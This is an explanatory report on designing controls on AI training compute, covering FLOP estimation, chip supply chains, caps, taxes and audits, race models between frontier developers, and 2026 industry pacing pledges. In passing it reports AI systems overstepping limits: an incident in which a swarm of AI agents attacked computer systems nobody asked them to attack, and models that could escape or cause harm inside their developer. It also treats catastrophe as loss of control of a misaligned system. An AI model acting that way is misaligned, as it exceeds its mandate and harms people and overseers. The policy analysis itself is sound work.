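# Designing controls on AI training compute: incentives, thresholds and enforcement

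## What compute controls are, and what designing one involves

Compute controls are rules that set conditions on access to computing power or on its use for training artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means both the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI and the amount of calculation they deliver. A government can license, tax or cap large training runs, require companies to report them, or decide who may buy the chips. Most of these rules target frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

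Some controls already exist. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point to American limits on chip sales to China, the extra duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the largest models, and the roughly $50 billion that the United States and the EU are each investing in their chip industries. Measures like these change what developers, cloud companies and chip makers find profitable. Those firms know far more about their own plans than any regulator does, and they will adjust to a new rule in whatever way suits them. Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for this situation, so that self-interested, better-informed parties still produce the outcome the designer wants.

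### Measuring a training run

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds text through the network as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

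Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive the usual rule of thumb. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

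An illustrative model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of nearly this size, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which includes the extra computation that long texts require. The rule can mislead for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The formula should include only the active parameters, so a model that activated 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters would need a tenth of the compute.

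A second method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of its top speed (an illustrative figure within the normal range of 20% to 60%), such a cluster would finish the 3.6 × 10^25-operation run in about 64 days. It would take six weeks at 60% and about four months at 20%.

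For a regulator, the two methods differ mainly in who has the necessary information. Parameter and token counts are trade secrets, whereas a cloud company or chip seller may also know how many chips a customer has and for how long. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation, with the other as a cross-check. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. On that margin, a reported 3.6 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25.

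Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its published summary, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fourteen times as much as the worked example.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Building a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute. It first argues that compute is important. The amount behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers kept paying for more because capability kept rising with it. The paper then scores each input on how easily a government can detect it, deny people access to it and count it, and on how concentrated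 its supply is. Compute scores high on all four, and no other input scores high on any. These scores are judgements, but later work such as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relies on much the same properties.

Detection is possible because large training runs need large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that kind needs permits and a grid connection. But owners can hide data centres underground or inside other industrial plants, and most large data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Even when a site is openly declared, its existence doesn't show what training happens there. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month, so a satellite image of it would be consistent with one enormous run,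 twenty smaller ones or none.

Denying access works because chips are physical. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. A published algorithm has neither limit, since anyone who downloads it can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the example of RSA encryption, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

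Outsiders have tested countability more thoroughly than the other properties. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a January 2026 database that put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI had to work from financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip makers often do not disclose exact sales. Measured growth also depends on the unit. According to later Epoch AI estimates, which the Russian site ixbt.com reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the stock's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, which matter more for running models than peak speed does. A regulator who counted only operations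 per second would miss much of the growth in capacity to serve agents.

Few firms stand at each stage of the supply chain:

| Stage | What it provides | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Plans for AI processors | Nvidia; Google and Amazon, largely for their own data centres |
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker |
| Fabrication | Finished processors | TSMC, with Samsung a distant second |
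| Memory | Fast memory packaged with the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Cloud computing | Data centres that rent out chips | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Development | Trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |

Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%, while Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian news report, puts its share of all AI computing capacity at just over 60%. Much of the gap probably arises because the second figure includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The use of compute is much less concentrated than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half.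 A rule that applies to chips in general will therefore affect many firms that train nothing near the frontier.

Controlling compute still gives only partial control over AI. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some narrow systems never needed much. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They expect compute rules to remain effective for the most capable models of the day as long as extra compute keeps bringing worthwhile gains, but not for any fixed level of capability.

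### What governments can do with the lever

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute policy: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is training what. Governments could gain it by requiring reports from developers and cloud companies, or through an international register of chips. Allocation means steering which AI gets built, by whom and how fast. A government might give cheap computing time to researchers working on defences against cyberattack, or buy most new chips and release them at a pace it judges safe. Enforcement means making people comply with other rules. The simplest method is to cut off a violator's access to compute. More ambitious methods build the rule into the hardware, with chips that can link to only a limited number of others, or that stop working unless a regulator renews a digital licence.

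The authors call the hardware ideas highly speculative, and they disagree about which policies on their list would be desirable. A register of training runs would be a target for spies, and a chip reserve would give its managers power over how fast a whole technical field advances.

Compute controls apply when a model is trained, while most product regulation applies once a product reaches the market. One reason to act earlier is that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, but running a copy takes few, and copies spread through leaks, theft or open release. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, before any customer sees it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment are necessary but would come too late for the worst cases.

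The controls on offer fall into five families.

- Reporting thresholds oblige a developer to notify the authorities once a run passes a stated size, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU. They supply information and, on their own, leave the developer free to train.
- Caps forbid training above a stated amount of compute, and licences permit it only to developers who meet certain conditions. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide version, a "pause button" that would block dangerous runs by restricting access to chips.
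- A tax sets a price on compute and lets developers decide how much to use. Compute permits fix the total amount instead, and the government sells or hands out rights to shares of it, which holders may be able to trade.
- Chip export controls limit which foreign buyers can obtain advanced chips or the machines that make them. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022.
- Subsidies make compute cheaper for work that the market neglects, such as academic research. The US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, is an example.

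### The designer's vocabulary

Suppose a regulator faces two developers, A and B. The figures here are illustrative. A plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and expects to earn $500 million from it. B plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and expects to earn $50 million. B's model is harmless. A's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion, and $60 million of safety testing would remove the danger.

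The expected damage from A's run is $500 million. But A can lose no more than the company is worth, say $10 billion, so its own share of the expected damage is only $10 million. A will not spend $60 million to save $10 million, although the public would benefit greatly if it did. The remaining $490 million is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than whoever causes it.

The regulator could order the tests, but it does not know which developer is planning the dangerous run. Developers have a lot of private information like this. Before the United States introduced a reporting rule in 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, its government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. Outsiders still have to estimate how much compute the biggest developers use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for five of them. If the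 regulator orders tests for everyone, B faces a $60 million bill on a $50 million project and abandons a harmless model. If it orders tests only for runs above 10^26 FLOP and takes each developer's word for the size, A will report a smaller run.

Suppose the regulator now audits one report in five at random and imposes a $400 million fine on any developer that understated its run. Lying saves A $60 million but costs it an expected $80 million, so A does better by telling the truth. B never had a reason to lie. The rule is now incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting and compliance are each party's best choice. For this to hold, the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, must exceed the gain from cheating. With a fine of $250 million, the expected penalty falls to $50 million, and lying again becomes A's better choice.

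Even if A declares its run honestly, it could rent $60 million worth of chips for safety tests and then use them to train its next product. Economists call this hidden action. The cloud company's invoice would be the same either way. Sastry and colleagues also warn that cloud companies have a profit motive to grant too much access, which makes them poor judges of who should have it. The regulator does better to attach the duty to something it can observe, such as test results that an outside auditor can reproduce.

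A can also move abroad. If it could earn $400 million there, it will accept the $60 million of testing, which leaves it $440 million. Once compliance costs more than $100 million, it will leave, and the danger will move with it. This limit is called the participation constraint, which means that a party must do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. A designer can meet it by making the scheme cheaper or by making the alternative worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the second approach, suggesting that the latest chips be reserved for developers who accept oversight. If A could earn only $250 million abroad without those chips, it would stay even at a compliance cost of $250 million.

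*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) applies the same branch of economics to AI systems already in use, where the private information is how much each affected person values or fears what the system does. With training, the designer has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Why do developers race, and what harm does the race cause that they do not pay for?
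2. Will scarcer or dearer compute lead them to put more effort into safety, or less?
3. Which instrument fits the problem: a cap, a tax, tradable permits, licences or subsidies?
4. What should count as training compute, and at what level should duties begin?
5. How should that level move as algorithms improve?
6. How can the regulator find out who is training what?
7. How many inspections, and how large a penalty, make cheating unprofitable?
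8. If the control limits chip sales, how will suppliers and the developers it shuts out respond?
9. What would bring rival countries into the scheme and keep them there?

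## Diagnosing the problem: why developers race without a control

Developer A, in the example above, skipped its safety tests because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on the public. Rivalry gives a developer another reason to skip them, even if a disaster would ruin the developer too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes that model as a static game, in which each developer decides only once and the wish to finish first can lead it to sacrifice safety.

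A simple game illustrates the same logic. Two evenly matched teams compete for a prize worth 100. Skipping safety work raises a team's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 75%, but if that team wins, there is a one-in-five chance that its system causes a disaster and destroys the prize. If both teams are careful, each expects 50. If only one skips safety, it expects 60 (75% of 100, less a fifth) and its rival expects 25. The rival then does better by skipping safety too, so both teams, each following its own interest, end up expecting 40 instead of 50.

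This leaves out too much for someone designing a control, because it doesn't separate the incentive to win the prize from the danger each team imposes on the other, and it doesn't let the teams observe and respond to each other's moves. Two economic models from autumn 2026 address these gaps.

### The contest and the shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each developer choose how much goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any one developer, by which Gan mainly means losing control of a misaligned system, wipes out the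 future profits of all three.

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means the developer has each dangerous model for longer. A year of safety learning reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. With Gan's numbers, this benefit outweighs the extra exposure, so delay reduces risk, though it would increase risk if there were no safety learning.

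To measure this, Gan adds up the hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe) over the whole takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−total hazard), so a total hazard of 1.39 means a 75% probability. The "value of a month" is how much the total hazard falls if all three developers delay one more month.

A developer accepts the extra month only if this value clears a hurdle:

hurdle = N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N]

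Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures impatience for profits. κ is the strength of the contest. At Gan's value of 7.5% a month, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, instead of one in three. π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan sets this share at one half.

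Arriving a month sooner is therefore worth 2.75% to a developer: 0.25% from earlier profits and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The developer weighs this against only a third of the safety benefit of a month's delay, because it counts the danger its speed adds to its own stake but not to its two rivals' stakes. So it won't slow down unless a month of delay cuts the total hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three developers equally, nobody would get ahead and all of the danger would count, so a month of delay would only have to cut the hazard by the discount rate, 0.25%.

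| Situation | Hurdle for a month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces at work | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: developers count harm to rivals as their own | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only: a lottery awards the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
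| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) If the common rule also raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability would drop to 4.1%.

How much the contest contributes depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest but leaving the shared hazard lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the full drop to 6%. If developers first take the harm to their rivals into account, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the full drop. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives triple weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

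Gan presents these numbers as part of a scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the count of three companies as judgements in a worked example. Gan then assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The exercise therefore cannot measure how strong the real contest is. It shows only that if developers do race that hard in the face of that much danger, impatience and shared hazard are too weak to explain it.

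The conclusion also weakens as the danger shrinks. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the contest's average share over the two orders of removal falls to 44%, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. Below about 11.8%, developers in the model would pass the 50% mark out of impatience alone, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates range from 5% to 10%, and argues that an estimate for a fast takeoff should be higher than a general one. That seems right, but a reader who still puts the probability near 10% has little reason to attribute the race to the prize.

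Two features of the common rule matter for turning it into a compute control. First, it limits the share of compute that goes to research, while total compute keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months a developer would own nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original stock. A cap on total compute would produce a different path, which Gan does not calculate. Second, the rule maximises the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which are a reason to go slower, and the benefits that customers lose through delay, which are a reason to go faster. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best it can achieve is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

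Gan also varies the number of developers. Two developers race at 11% research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four or five race at the ceiling of 95% research, which raises the probability to 81%. These figures assume that splitting the industry among more companies doesn't change its total danger at a given speed. If each additional developer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer up to five.

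In Gan's model, open publication would slow developers to the pace of the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each developer's research would move all of them forward together. This would remove both the contest and the uncounted harm. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it reaches foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model also leaves out misuse, since its catastrophe is a loss of control rather than an attack by someone who read the findings.

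Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction just over a quarter as large as the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone.

### When developers would slow down on their own

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and observe each other's changes. Speed ranges from zero (a full pause) to one (the maximum). A "safety threshold", representing the state of alignment research or of public preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below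 the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk persists, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Firms race when they move at full speed and pace when they move along the threshold at speed g.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. When both advance together at full speed, profits therefore grow at α − β a year. When both pace, they grow at only g(α − β), but without danger. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is worth

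- 1 / [r − g(α − β)] if both firms pace forever
- 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ] if both race forever

The "effective hazard", λ, is the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the true risk, which may rise as the firms pull further ahead of safety. Joint pacing pays both firms at least as well as joint racing when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

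which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability (g = 0.5) and racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year (α − β = 0.2). The firms then do better by pacing once the effective hazard reaches 0.10 a year, roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster in each year of racing. The threshold is very sensitive to how lucrative AI is. If racing doubled profits every year, it would rise to about 0.35.

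Both firms may fail to pace even when both would gain from it. For pacing to last, it must also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the same threshold as before. A firm that breaks away and races sets the frontier by itself, so it can secure at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, and it will break away if that payoff exceeds the payoff from pacing. When λ is above the threshold, the prospect that a rival will respond to a breakaway by racing can keep both firms pacing.

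Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher level of danger, (1 − g)α. A firm whose rival races no matter what gets nothing from the rival in return for slowing down. It gives up growth at the full rate α rather than the smaller α − β, so the danger must be greater before it slows down. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

The next table continues the example with α = 0.5, β = 0.3, a discount rate of 25% a year, and a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold. These values give cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.25. The last column shows how long a firm could hide its progress before pacing broke down.

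| Effective hazard a year | Better for both firms | Equilibrium if progress is visible | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing | Racing only | None |
| 0.12 | Pacing | Racing or pacing | About 11 months |
| 0.15 | Pacing | Racing or pacing | About 28 months |
| 0.30 | Pacing | Pacing only | Any length |

A government's job is fairly easy in the middle rows. Both firms want to pace if they believe the other will, so credible information about the rival may be enough. The top row is harder because both firms prefer to race at a hazard of 0.05, though the public, which shares the disaster but not the profits, may find a one-in-twenty yearly risk intolerable. Reassurance will not slow these firms, so a control has to change the payoff from racing. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. With g at 0.8 instead of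 0.5, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

Concealment matters because AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead that remains after its rival finds out and starts racing. The firm gains more from this when the delay is longer. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work within the company. Their assumption that a hidden model is harmless until release is optimistic, because a model that could escape or do damage inside the company would add risk during the delay as well.

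The two papers disagree about whether voluntary pledges can hold. In Gan's model, a pledge to keep to the common pace would collapse because each developer gains by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can hold if the danger is great enough and cheating is detected soon enough. The difference is mostly whether developers can observe and respond to each other's actions, which a regulator can influence directly.

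### Markets that reward safety

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer.

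Part of the reward for safety is that fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which lets it take business from its rivals. Business stealing also drives Gan's contest, but here it favours the careful firm. In an illustrative case with three agencies selling half-interchangeable services, a small cut in one agency's costs is, by Tsoy's formulas, worth two-thirds more to that agency than to the industry. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. Stronger competition does not always increase safety, though, because it also reduces the profits that fund safety spending.

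The supplier of the AI model behaves differently. Its safety work benefits every agency at once, but it recovers only part of that benefit in the fees it negotiates, and in the main version of the analysis it isn't liable for accidents. It may therefore spend too little on safety, and so may frontier developers, who are in the same position.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic output, that more training data can reduce. This restriction reconciles the paper with the race models. A travel agency is soon harmed by its own chatbot's mistakes, and its customers can go elsewhere, but nobody can switch supplier after a catastrophe that destroys the whole industry. Good results on everyday safety are therefore weak evidence that the market will handle the worst cases.

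Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that reputation can do more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to keep up. The main example is recruitment. When new employees have turned down other companies, Amodei asks them to tell those companies which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that the companies soon become interested in it. The evidence is one executive's account of their own firm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A more serious problem, which Amodei concedes, is that the method works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

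### Calls, pauses and promises in 2026

By mid-2026, developers had begun to ask for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development because its models were increasingly able to design their successors (Semafor, *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement on pacing (cited in Fudenberg and Koh). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called directly for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

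Amodei's first reason was that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Gan makes the same claim by assigning a positive value to an extra month, and both claims are judgements about how quickly safety research produces results.

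The plan that followed is close to what the race models would predict. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, which does little to reduce its lead. Amodei left limits on speed, which could reduce that lead a great deal, to agreement among companies and then among governments.

Rivals endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI, who replied, "Dario is right." The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters and President Trump to the opponents. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step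 Plan*, Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from release. Fudenberg and Koh find pacing hardest to sustain under that arrangement, because leads would grow unseen while public products stayed the same.

Endorsing a control requires little of a company, and these endorsements came from interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out that every new capability could help justify their funding. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents. The models can't reveal a company's motives, because Gan's common rule is by construction the one that maximizes the developers' combined earnings. A company might ask for it out of fear, greed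 or both. Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence of their motives.

Both leading companies did slow their own work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, says that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It used the time for safety and security work. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using a new one to help build later ones. Amodei recommended that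 the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

The developers in Gan's model would never pause, so these pauses count against a strict reading of it. But they were small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown and also supplied Gan's scenario, so Lifland's figures and Gan's are not independent. The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures, though, because a company that postpones one training run while its researchers keep working loses little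 speed.

OpenAI also complained of making such decisions without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. This is the information problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's response also fits the model. It decided to publish a measure of its AI models' progress, despite the commercial sensitivity, and called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

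The industry's joint answer so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast the companies may develop AI.

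In Gan's model, such an accord does not change the race, because a developer still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could help by raising the effort that goes into safety, but the racers' response would offset part of the benefit. If every developer raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the racers would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Gan notes that the model does not cover the quality of the audits, which might catch dangers that a percentage of compute does not represent.

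The companies also can't simply add a speed limit by private agreement. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. By November Amodei was proposing legislation with a speed limit on AI's use in improving AI and a broader provision for pacing frontier AI development. The essay also says self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution.

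## Predicting what scarcer or dearer compute does to safety effort

A government that wants developers to slow down can ration compute or make it more expensive. Either measure takes chips away from safety research as well as capability research, because both run on the same machines. Whether the public is safer as a result depends on how developers divide their remaining compute and how much more safety work a more capable model needs.

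### When dearer compute makes developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute at a set price and divide it between performance and safety. Two formulas describe what a developer gets for its money:

- performance: p = B × (performance compute)^β
- safety: s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure the developer's productivity. The safety score s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4:1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β describe the returns to extra compute. If both are 0.5, quadrupling performance compute doubles performance, and quadrupling safety compute doubles the odds. The exponent θ (theta) measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. If θ is 2, doubling performance divides the odds by four unless the developer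 does more safety work. θ can be negative in markets where an unsafe product would not count as a good one, as with self-driving cars.

The developers compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster destroys the prize and harms every developer. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have 4:1 odds of avoiding one, the chance that both do is 64%. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

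When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if, and only if,

θ > α/β

The condition comes from changing both kinds of compute in the same proportion. Putting the first formula into the second shows that s is proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both amounts by c, its odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). In a cut, c is below one, so the odds improve when the exponent is negative (θβ > α). The next table illustrates this for a developer that loses half its compute and keeps the same split, with α = β = 0.5 and starting odds of 4:1.

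| θ | Odds of no disaster after the cut | Chance of no disaster | Safety compute needed to double performance at constant odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7:1 | 85% | 16 times as much |
| 1 | 4:1 | 80% | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.4:1 | 77% | Twice as much |

The result follows from the last column. Doubling performance takes four times the performance compute in every row. If θ is 2, a developer that doubles its performance needs 16 times the safety compute to stay equally safe, so safety requires a larger share of its chips as it grows, and a cut in compute reduces that share. If θ is 0.5, the share needed for safety shrinks as the developer grows, and a cut increases it.

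Developers would also change how they split compute between safety and performance. The model's first-order conditions imply that a developer moves compute towards performance when its odds improve, because extra safety then adds less, and towards safety when they worsen. In the cases in the table, this adjustment makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it. The same reasoning applies to a ration that cuts every developer's compute by the same proportion. Neither measure makes the race less intense, because an equal cut leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged, so any gain in safety comes from building weaker models.

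### Cheaper compute for one developer

Few measures affect every developer equally. A public computing programme or an exemption makes compute cheaper for some than for others, and cloud companies already give favoured partners discounts. Jensen and colleagues therefore also simulate discounts for a single developer.

Making compute almost free for one developer brings the chance of avoiding disaster close to 100%. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can put less effort into performance and use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, safety first falls and then rises as the price drops. A modest discount leaves rivals able to compete, and the favoured developer puts too much of the extra compute into performance.

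Giving a discount to the more careful developer is not always the safer choice. One study compared the effects of halving the price for each of two developers. They were equally skilled at safety work, but one judged its difficulty correctly and the other thought it easier than it was. When only the winner could cause a disaster, the discount did more good with the careful developer if its rival was extremely complacent. If the rival was only somewhat complacent, the discount could do more good with the rival, because a complacent developer that falls behind cuts safety more to catch up than a careful one does. When any developer could cause a disaster, the careful developer was not guaranteed to be the better choice even if its rival was extremely complacent.

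In one simulated scenario, a developer was more careful because it expected to lose twice as much as its rival in a disaster. The discount did more good when it went to the less worried rival, at every value of θ tested. In another scenario, one developer was instead twice as productive at raising performance. When θ was high, giving the discount to the stronger developer was safer than giving it to the weaker one, but giving no discount was safest.

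A government that picks a "responsible" developer and sells it cheap chips could therefore make matters worse. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen doubts that price changes alone are a promising way to improve safety and prefers discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. Requiring an audit ties the discount to safety itself.

### How much is known about θ

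Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they used a program to compute each developer's best response to the others, repeating this until the choices stopped changing. They checked each claim at a finite set of test points. The scaling argument gives the result on prices some independent support, but the results on subsidies rest on the simulations alone.

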